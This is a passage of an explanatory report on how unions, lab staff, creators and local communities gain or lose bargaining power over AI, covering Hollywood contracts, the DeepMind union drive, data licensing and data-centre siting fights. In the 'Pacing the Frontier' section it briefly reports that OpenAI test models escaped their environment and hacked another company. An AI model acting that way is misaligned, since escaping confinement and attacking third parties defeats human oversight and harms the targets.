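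In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to find out how computers would affect its members' jobs. In 1975, a national agreement between Norway's main union and employers' federations gave workers a right to information about planned computer systems and let them elect a representative on the issue. In the 1980s, researchers on the UTOPIA project built mock-ups with Nordic graphic workers so that typographers could try out page-making tools before a manufacturer finished them. Workers therefore influenced how the tools were developed as well as how employers used them.

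Pandey and Saxena attribute the force of UTOPIA's agreement to the union's independence from the institution it was dealing with. Other unions have since won enforceable agreements on AI, but these mostly cover its use in their own workplaces.

### Hollywood

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, text produced by AI doesn't count as literary or source material, so a studio can't hand a writer an AI draft and pay her the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios must disclose when material they give writers came from AI, and they can't make writers use AI tools. The guild can take a breach to arbitration.

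The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts. The guild only reserved the right to argue that such training broke the contract or the law. Studios usually own the scripts they commission, so a writer can't block a training licence on her own.

The 2026 contract barely changed this. The studios must now notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence and any payment, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026). The studios did not promise to pay, according to Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026). The guild's priority was its health plan, which had lost $122 million in two years and will receive $321 million in new contributions. The contract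 also runs for four years instead of the usual three. It was approved by 90.4% of the 4,738 members who voted, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). At the time, the guild's West Coast office staff had been on strike for two months, partly over AI protections.

The performers' union SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023 and won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers. The 2026 negotiations dealt with "synthetic performers", which AI generates without copying anyone in particular. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026) describes a memorandum in which producers say they don't intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it would bring "significant additional value". The two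 sides didn't define that phrase, but SAG-AFTRA can negotiate over each planned use, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

Two other terms are firmer. A producer must have a business reason it can state before scanning a performer, and it can't use a digital replica to replace a performer during a strike. The strike clause may be the most valuable term because it protects the union's ability to strike, which is how it enforces the others.

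Some of the employers in these negotiations also own frontier compute. The studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, represents Amazon's film business as well as Disney and Netflix. But the contracts apply to Amazon as a film producer and don't affect what it does with its data centres.

### Microsoft and the German works councils

In December 2023 Microsoft agreed to terms on AI with ZeniMax Workers United, a union of video game testers at one of its subsidiaries. Microsoft must notify the union when AI may affect its members' work, and bargain over the effects if the union asks.

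That month Microsoft also announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and promised to brief union leaders on AI and pass workers' feedback to its developers. This is one of the few union agreements that concern how a company builds AI, but Microsoft kept the right to ignore the feedback, so the agreement is at about L1 on the Democracy Levels. The partnership also includes a framework for Microsoft to stay neutral when its employees organise, which could do more for workers because a recognised union can demand a contract.

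German workers have a stronger right that doesn't depend on a strike or their employer's goodwill. A workplace's staff elect its works council, whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, which includes most software that logs who did what.

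If the employer and the works council disagree, a conciliation board decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its decision takes the place of an agreement. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays. Oakland's privacy commission, which had no staff and depended on the police for information, would have benefited from a similar rule.

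The right has limits even inside the workplace. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop a company from allowing ChatGPT at work. Employees used private accounts that the company couldn't see, so the court found that the company wasn't monitoring them.

| Agreement or law | What workers can insist on | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild contracts, 2023 and 2026 | No AI-written source material, disclosure, free choice of tools; notice and discussion of training licences | Use, with a weak right concerning development |
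| SAG-AFTRA contracts, 2023 and 2026 | Consent and pay for replicas; bargaining over synthetic performers | Use |
| Microsoft and ZeniMax Workers United | Notice and bargaining over the effects of AI | Use |
| Microsoft and the AFL-CIO | Information and a channel for feedback | Development, but only as advice |
| German works councils | Joint decision on technology that can monitor staff | Use in one workplace |

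### People who build the models

Staff at AI companies do the development work, and few other people can replace them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter that helped bring back Sam Altman. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the board with almost no staff. The employees risked little because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares.

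The episode shows how much leverage lab staff can have, but they used it to defeat a board whose duty was to the company's mission. Employees have no more of a public mandate than investors do, and they share some of their financial interests.

Google's staff have tried to influence military contracts, with mixed results. Thousands signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a US defence programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let its contract expire in 2019. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and Maven has reportedly helped to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In 2024, Google fired 28 employees who took part in protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon to serve the Israeli government, as The National's *Google workers demand union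 recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports. Workers who protest at one lab therefore risk dismissal, and a rival supplier may take over the work.

#### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union. The company replied that the staff as a whole had not voted on unionising (Fortune, 2026). The organisers wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore an abandoned promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. Some discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving products such as Gemini but continue their other work.

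Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined to recognise the unions for bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday" but agreed to mediated talks. The talks failed. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot, according to a WIRED report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

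Winning a vote on union recognition became easier in April 2026. A union now needs only a majority of the votes cast, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Previously the majority also had to include at least 40% of the workers concerned, or 480 in a group of 1,200. If 500 people in that group vote now, 251 are enough. Unions can still lose. Staff at Rockstar Games in the UK voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognition in November 2026, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

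A DeepMind union would then face legal limits on what it could bargain and strike over. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company considers matters such as holiday pay and hours open to bargaining, but not which contracts staff work on. Britain's compulsory recognition rules cover only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. British law also protects strikes only if they concern employment matters, so a strike aimed mainly at a government's conduct in a war would probably not qualify. The individual right to refuse a project has better prospects, because it concerns a worker's duties.

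Steinhorn's sources, who support the union, say that management worries about losing researchers and has been cautious about opposing them too openly. The sources may be overstating their strength. But DeepMind is already preparing to amend contracts that placed a lifetime ban on staff criticising it, after a researcher, Sofia Liguori, resigned and published her contract before any ballot and without a strike.

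#### Organising in the United States

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that staff at American AI labs don't need a formal union. Federal labour law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, and leading researchers are so hard to replace that a company would negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to leave. Many safety demands are also workplace issues, including whistleblower protection, safety team staffing, and the automation of AI research, which threatens the researchers' own jobs.

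Employees can strike over matters unrelated to their work, but the company may then lawfully fire them. According to the essay, firing star researchers would be too expensive and embarrassing. That is probably true of a large group but less so of three people. The law also does not protect supervisors or many managers, and some of the most influential researchers lead teams.

If a chief executive says a rival will build a risky system first, organised staff at both companies could threaten to strike together. Competition law gives unions more freedom to coordinate than it gives companies. But unions can lose that freedom when they agree with employers to restrict a market, so an agreement between two labs and their staff to slow research would need careful legal advice.

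Demands unrelated to working conditions have so far had little success without a threat to leave. In November 2026 Google said it would cut off access to its search engine for schools that turn off its Gemini AI tools. Hundreds of employees signed an Alphabet Workers Union petition asking it to reverse the decision. The union has more than 1,000 members but no right to bargain for Google's workforce. Management acknowledged the petition but did not respond to its demands, according to Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026). The New York, Los Angeles and Chicago school districts, which are discussing other search engines, may have more influence.

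#### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that test models had escaped their environment and hacked another company, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A late-July version had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace.

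The developers did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start on their own.

Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. In September Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The US government also agreed to a dialogue on AI with China, the closest thing so far to the international effort the signatories wanted. But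 around the same time, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

The letter may have helped, but OpenAI's security incidents added pressure in the same direction. The signatories did not say what they would do if the government refused. Some ran the companies concerned and could have slowed them without asking anyone, although they would have risked falling behind rivals. The letter was therefore a statement of shared opinion, much like the output of a deliberation tool, and the signatories did not use their leverage as employees.

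### Writers, artists and the data they supply

A data strike is an organised refusal to supply the data that a company's models need. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They found that strikes could be effective and could strengthen an ordinary boycott, because a company that loses a customer also loses that customer's data.

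Language models are harder to deprive of data. A writer who stops publishing doesn't remove the work that developers have already copied, and 100,000 words is one part in 100 million of a 10-trillion-word training set. Contributors often don't control the copies held by the sites where they post, either. In 2024, some users of the programming site Stack Overflow deleted or defaced their own answers after it made a deal with OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended accounts. Reddit faced a much larger protest in 2023, when thousands of its communities went private over new charges for access to its data. It kept the charges and later licensed its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year.

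Website owners have had more effect. Longpre and colleagues reported in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that, within about a year, sites had barred AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the text in the most important sources of one widely used training set, and from about 5% of the text in the whole set. Sites mostly do this with a text file, which crawlers can ignore unless a court or a technical block enforces it.

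#### What the settlements bought

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to retrain or withdraw any model, and the settlement did not license future training.

The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, and Anthropic had begun buying printed books and scanning them. At $30 each, 480,000 books would cost $14.4 million, about 1% of the settlement. If other courts agree, American authors can sue over pirated copies but can't stop a developer from buying one copy of a published book and training on it.

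Settlements with music companies have changed training more directly. In late 2025 Warner Music settled with Suno, which generates songs from text prompts, and Suno said it would replace its existing models with licensed ones. Universal Music made a deal with a similar company, Udio, for a new service trained on licensed music. Neither amount was public. Three companies control most of the recorded music that such a generator needs, and its songs compete directly with theirs. Book authors are scattered, and a general chatbot can do without most of their books.

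Collective licensing is meant to solve the problem of scattered ownership by having one society represent thousands of rights holders, sell a single licence and divide the fees among them. STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters, launched such a licence for AI training in September 2025. In the United States, freelancers who agree on a common price can break competition law because they count as separate businesses. ASCAP and BMI, the main American songwriters' societies, have long operated under court decrees for this reason.

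A licence usually gives creators payment but little influence over what the developer does next. A collecting society could in theory refuse to license work to any company that ignored a public decision on AI safety, but its members would have to give up their fees for a cause unconnected with their rights. I know of no society that has tried this.

### How long will this leverage last?

Two works published in 2025 argue that this bargaining power is temporary. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI can do this work more cheaply, the pressure to treat people well weakens, even if no one intended that and no AI system sought power. The losses also reinforce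 one another. For example, a company that needs fewer workers can spend more on lobbying, and voters whose income depends on the state find it harder to oppose its policies.

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Governments that depend on oil revenue often invest less in their people because they don't need a productive population to tax. Drago and Laine expect states and companies with capable AI to have the same incentive. They predict that companies will automate junior jobs first and then work upwards, so the people with the most bargaining power would be the last to lose it.

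Critics can reply that political power has never depended on work alone. Pensioners are among the most courted voters in rich democracies. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it saved much of the income for its citizens. But this is reassuring only for countries whose institutions are strong before the money arrives, and only if votes continue to determine policy. Peixoto's American examples of stalled reforms put that second condition in doubt.

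Economists would add that partial automation can make the remaining workers more valuable. Suppose a research project has ten essential steps and AI can do nine. A strike by the workers who do the tenth still stops the project, and each day of delay wastes much more output than it did before automation. Their leverage could therefore stay high, or even rise, until AI can do the last step, and then collapse.

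Evidence from the labs fits an early stage of this. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

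An outside test found larger gaps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how close the labs are to replacing researchers, and the labs have newer models than the ones tested.

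OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The writers' contract runs until 1 May 2030, so if OpenAI came anywhere near its target, the guild would next negotiate in a very different labour market. Workers who expect their leverage to shrink should ask for terms that don't depend on it. A German works council, for example, has statutory rights whether or not its members could stop production. SAG-AFTRA's ban on using replicas during a strike is also useful, but the union would have to defend it again in 2030.

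### Where a deliberation tool could help

Unions already consult large numbers of people before bargaining. In 2017 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall surveyed about 680,000 employees on working time. It then demanded a right to shorter hours, held strikes, and in 2018 won a right for many workers to cut their week to 28 hours for up to two years. The survey did not include the discussion or the search for common ground that a tool like Polis is meant to provide. No union appears to have used Polis, the Habermas Machine or a citizens' assembly to write its demands on AI. The nearest case is the dispute between Taiwan's taxi drivers and Uber, which went through vTaiwan, but the government ran that process.

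A deliberation tool could be most useful in forming demands. DeepMind's organisers, for example, want to attract colleagues who care about military work, others who fear losing their jobs and perhaps some who worry about AI's risks to humanity. A Polis map could show which demands all these groups would accept. Staff could take part anonymously, just as the two DeepMind employees spoke anonymously to Steinhorn.

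Deliberation tools are harder to apply to ratification. Members vote yes or no on a whole contract. The writers' deal won 90.4% of votes, but it also rescued their health plan, so the result doesn't show what they thought of its AI terms. SAG-AFTRA's contract won 91.42% of votes on a turnout of 19.25%, so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. A random sample of members could study the AI terms and publish its view before the vote, but it could not replace the vote, because members expect a say on their own pay.

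Authors, freelancers and people who label data for AI companies have no union to consult them. A deliberation tool could help them find common demands, but they would still need a lawsuit, a collecting society or a new union to press those demands.

Who organises the bargaining also matters. An American company that set up its own staff panel to negotiate working conditions could break a 1935 law against employer-dominated labour organisations. Congress passed the law because companies had been creating unions they controlled and could ignore. Critics now make a similar complaint about AI consultations.

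Unions could also bargain for demands from the wider public. American teachers' unions call this bargaining for the common good. In 2019 the Chicago Teachers Union struck for 11 school days and won higher pay and commitments to put a nurse and a social worker in every school. A union at an AI lab could likewise demand that the company follow a citizens' assembly's recommendation on testing. That would put some pressure on the company to follow the recommendation and give the staff a better claim to speak for people outside the company. The staff would have to be willing to strike for it, and in Britain they would have to tie it to their own working conditions to keep their legal protection.

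## Can communities refuse land, power and water to data centres?

Every data centre has to stand on a particular piece of land, so whoever controls that land, or the water and electricity around it, may be able to withhold something an AI company needs. The best-documented conflicts are in the United States, where local opposition stopped more projects in 2026 than in any earlier year.

### Who has to agree?

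A large American project usually needs most of these permissions:

| Permission | Who grants it | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, or a special permit to use the land | Planning commission, then often the city council or county board | Speak at hearings; in some places, overturn the decision by referendum |
| Annexation into a city, to get its services | City council | Speak before the council votes |
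| Water | City utility, or the state for private wells | Press the council over city water; little say over wells |
| Grid connection and power contract | The utility, often with a state commission's approval | Comment; in ten states, elect the commissioners |
| Electricity tariff | State utility commission | Comment, or formally join the case |
| Air permit for generators and turbines | State or local environmental regulator, under federal law | Comment, and sometimes sue |

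Residents have most influence when a developer needs land rezoned, and may have none when the land is already zoned for industry. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, said a developer could build on industrial land outside the cities without a hearing or a vote, according to KJZZ's *Pima County hears public input on proposed data center rules* (2026). The county paused such projects for four months while it wrote new rules. Arizona's property rights laws can make it hard for local governments to refuse a project if their zoning codes don't already cover data centres.

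Colossus 3 is a much larger test. SpaceX, which took over xAI in early 2026, wants to build this $50 billion campus for training AI models in Cochise County, Arizona. It would draw up to 6 gigawatts, more than six times the capacity of Colossus 2. The county's planning and zoning commission was due to vote on 9 December. If a majority approved the project, it could go ahead without a vote by the elected supervisors unless they appealed, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026).

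The Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, must also approve the power agreements. Its members are elected, and in November voters added two Democrats to what had been a Republican stronghold (KJZZ's *SpaceX is behind proposed data center in Cochise County* (2026)). Utility commissions get little public attention, but this one could stop a project that the county had approved.

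### Tucson and Project Blue

On 17 June 2025, Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell 290 acres near Tucson to a developer, Beale Infrastructure, for $20.8 million. The county's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025) projected an investment of more than $3.6 billion and about 180 permanent jobs. Tucson was supposed to annex the site and supply recycled water for cooling, and the city's *Project Blue* page described the sale as contingent on annexation.

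That August, Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex the land. Beale said the annexation clause existed to protect the buyer, waived it, and continued under the county's jurisdiction, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). The company also switched to a closed-loop air-cooling system that didn't need city water. Amazon, the planned operator, withdrew after that change.

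In December 2025 the state commission approved the power contract by 4 votes to 1. One commissioner pointed out that the utility must serve all customers in its territory (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2025). Construction is now under way. The first phase could be complete by the end of 2028, though the county had originally hoped to have a building running in 2027 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

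The council's refusal changed the cooling system, probably lost Beale its main customer and may have contributed to the delay. It didn't stop the project, because Beale could do without the one thing the city controlled. It isn't clear that the refusal saved groundwater. The original plan used recycled water for cooling and included a promise to replace the water consumed, while the new one relies on wells with permits to pump 96 acre-feet (about 31 million gallons) a year. The county had more leverage as the owner of the land, but it had agreed to sell before the city voted.

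### What voters decided in 2026

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year.

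Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that everywhere except Harwood, voters banned data centres or halted all planned ones. In Bonatesta's less dramatic breakdown, voters approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria, all three in Maine. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, the spending was much less effective than the companies might have expected.

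Ohio had the most measures. These are some of the results listed in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026):

- Trenton banned data centres above 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour.
- Wilmington reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres beside a proposed campus, with at least 79% in favour on each of four parcels.
- Grove City now requires a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. This passed with 54.6%.
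- Piqua banned data centres above 25 megawatts and removed three city commissioners, each by at least 70%.

The commissioners in Piqua had approved a Meta data centre a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Because of recalls like these, officials who approve a project risk losing office, in Piqua and probably in nearby towns too.

Grove City's rule is at about L4 on the Democracy Levels, because the size of a project automatically triggers a binding vote. Facebook's user votes had a similar design, but Facebook could abolish them, whereas a developer can't abolish a city charter. Janesville, Wisconsin, also approved a voting requirement for a site where a company had proposed an $8 billion data centre. The organisers needed 3,915 signatures and the clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters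 to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative* (2026).

These votes mostly affect future projects. State law often protects approvals that a developer already holds, a principle known as vested rights, and WVXU expects permitted projects in Ohio to largely proceed.

Megawatt limits also don't correspond closely to what AI developers can do. A cap of 25 megawatts would keep out the giant campuses that now train the leading models. But a 25-megawatt site as efficient as Europe's JUPITER supercomputer could, in about 11 weeks, train a model large enough to fall under California's SB 53.

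### State moratoria

Lawmakers filed more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria that quarter. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York later became the first state to impose a moratorium (McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026)).

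In August, Texas paused some approvals for data centres to connect to its grid. Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor, wants an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded sites.

Many local governments have adopted moratoria on data centres. Ohio alone had 125 before its November votes, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. A moratorium is usually a pause that gives officials time to write new rules, not a permanent refusal. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to impose one after hearing doubts about their legal authority (Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026)).

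### How many projects have communities stopped?

Several organisations count cancelled or delayed data centre projects, but they use different criteria. Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site, counts cancellations that followed local opposition. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) reports Heatmap Pro's totals as two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports Heatmap Pro's figures for 2026. Data Center Watch, a research group, also counts delays. The consultancy Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) analysed 46 cancelled, stalled or withdrawn projects. Relae counts projects stopped by community pushback, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports its results.

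| Compiler | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 projects, at least 4.7 GW |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | At least $260bn |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130bn |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68bn |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 projects, $64bn |

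For July to September 2026, Heatmap Pro's figure is about $130 billion, twice Relae's. Heatmap Pro says its totals are probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Its totals also leave out some projects stalled by the state moratoria in Texas and New York. Data Center Watch's totals could be too high, because they combine projects that have been stopped for good with projects that have only been delayed.

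Relae's 16 cases are the easiest to classify. Local governments denied seven projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. None of these published totals shows how many developers then built the same capacity elsewhere, so we can't use them to estimate how much less compute the country will have.

The totals are also modest beside the industry's plans. The 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The $260 billion looks much larger beside the more than $800 billion that the biggest technology companies expect to spend in 2026. But the cancelled projects' costs would have been spread over several years, so they shouldn't be subtracted from a single year's spending.

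### Building somewhere else

A refusal by one community doesn't reduce national capacity if another accepts the project. Heatmap Pro's data suggest that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled. Suppose, then, that each community a company approaches has an even chance of refusing. If the company has three suitable sites, the chance that all three refuse is

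0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight

If each community independently had a 50% chance of refusing a data centre, a company with ten suitable sites would have about a one in a thousand chance of being refused at all of them. On average it would be refused about once before it succeeded, so if each failed attempt took six months, local opposition would delay it by about six months.

This simple model probably understates the effect, because refusals aren't independent. Towns learn from successful campaigns elsewhere, and Heatmap Pro's August poll found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home. Sites that can supply a gigawatt soon are also scarce, and even a six-month delay matters to a company competing to release the best model.

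Rules that cover a larger area leave companies fewer other places to build. The group Conserve Ohio wants voters in 2027 to ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. Some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives have called for a national moratorium, which would leave companies to look abroad for sites.

Local limits may also strengthen the companies that already own frontier compute. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes early signs that finished and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to build.

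### Generating power on site

A company that can't get enough electricity from the grid can bring its own generators. xAI says it built the first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, in four months. Gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi help power the company's Memphis sites. A Reuters investigation cited by KJZZ found that the company had failed to get federal air permits for more than 50 of the turbines. Mississippi officials let the company run them for a year without permits, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing on behalf of residents. The company avoided waiting for the grid, but the case doesn't show that it could have built without land.

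Developers can get round a refusal of electricity by using on-site power, but they still need land for the data centre. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy planned a 150-megawatt gas plant that would sell electricity directly to a data centre next door, so the project would have needed much less from the grid. Voters then banned data centres within the city, with nearly 77% in favour.

KJZZ reports that SpaceX would rely on gas turbines at Colossus 3 until the local utility could supply 6 gigawatts. According to *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*, the company told the state regulator that it would not build a gas-fired power plant. Both statements could be true if the turbines are temporary. Nationally, on-site generation lets construction continue despite a crowded grid, but it costs more and often increases pollution nearby.

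### When a state or a court overrides the refusal

Some states have taken the decision away from local governments. Pandey and Saxena observe that some jurisdictions have responded to opposition by strengthening public input, while others have moved to preempt local review. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that stops counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to data centres the state certifies as "high impact". Residents can still lobby the state, but they can't refuse such a project through their own council.

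Developers can also sue. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and allowed the project in return for about $14 million towards fire services, farmland protection and other local purposes. Fortune (2026) puts the project at $16 billion and says residents had voted against it, but the formal refusal came from their elected board. A developer of that size can pay for a long lawsuit more easily than a small township can.

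Preemption protects national capacity more reliably than the other routes because it stops communities from refusing projects. If enough states with land and power adopt it, they can host the projects that other states turn away.

### What communities get in return

Communities that can't or won't refuse a project can bargain over its terms. Pima County's supervisors approved an agreement with Beale, again by 3–2, in December 2025. AZ Luminaria (2025) lists its main terms:

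- The site will use water only for domestic needs such as bathrooms and kitchens.
- Beale will make "commercially reasonable efforts" to match all its electricity use with renewable energy, and an independent verifier will check each year.
- Beale will donate $15 million over the life of the project, including $5 million at first for scholarships, trade schools and apprenticeships.

Supervisor Andrés Cano, who voted against the agreement, called it a "press release with an exit door". Its energy promise is loose, because if renewable power became expensive, Beale could argue that buying it was no longer commercially reasonable. The earlier sale contract had stronger terms, which let the county buy back the land for nonperformance and charge penalties if the developer missed its employment targets.

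Perry, Ohio, went further and now requires developers who want certain tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises on jobs and tax revenue. The bond binds developers more effectively than a donation or a statement of intent because the village no longer has to pursue a company for money after it breaks a promise.

Special electricity tariffs can affect many projects at once. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio under which new data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The utility said data centres' requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13. Much of the lost demand was probably speculative, because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project. But a tariff can deter a weak proposal without anyone campaigning against it.

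#### Does anyone bargain over AI itself?

The terms reported in these cases deal with water, noise, bills, jobs and land, which residents say they care about most. None of the terms concerns how a company develops or uses AI. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she isn't against AI in general.

American law also discourages such terms. The Supreme Court has held that when a government demands land or money as a condition of a building permit, the demand must be connected and roughly proportionate to the project's effects. A rule about noise fits easily within that principle, but a rule that the operator must test its models for biological risks would be much harder to defend as a permit condition.

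A government has more freedom when it sells land or offers a tax break, because the company doesn't have a right to either. Pima County could have tried to require, as a condition of the sale, that the operator let in independent safety auditors. But it didn't know who the operator would be. Cano said the county should have insisted on finding out, and Beale, as a developer, couldn't have promised much about another company's models. A buyer with other sites available might also have walked away.

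Counties could strengthen their bargaining position by agreeing on a standard clause, as public buyers do with software contracts. The clause would be most effective at the few sites that can supply several gigawatts, because companies have fewer alternatives there.

### Could a citizens' panel help?

None of the siting decisions described here used Polis, a citizens' assembly or a similar process. Pima County, for example, held a consultation on its new rules for data centres and received between 1,200 and 1,500 comments, most of which simply opposed data centres. Its chief zoning inspector asked for evidence-backed suggestions, such as how far data centres should be from neighbouring properties, and said that comments supported by sound research would go to the planning commission. Pandey and Saxena's legibility trap predicts this kind of filtering. The staff were writing rules for data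 centres, not deciding whether to allow them, but this left most of the commenters without a place to be heard.

In 2016, South Australia's government asked a citizens' jury whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. About 350 people took part, and two-thirds rejected the idea under any circumstances. The opposition party then withdrew its support, and the government dropped the plan the following year. The jury had no legal power, but the project needed political backing for many years, so losing that support was enough to end it.

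A data centre is a harder case for a panel, because a company may need only one vote and can start building within months. The panel would have to meet before officials sell or rezone the land. In Pima County, that would have meant meeting before June 2025, when the proposed operator was still secret.

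## Could the power to run the chips be shared?

A developer that loses one site can look for another, but almost every site needs chips from the same few suppliers. Some researchers want chips that will carry out a large training run only if several separate parties agree, and one of those parties could be a panel of citizens. Nobody appears to have built such a system. Governments already decide who can buy advanced chips and, increasingly, who can rent them.

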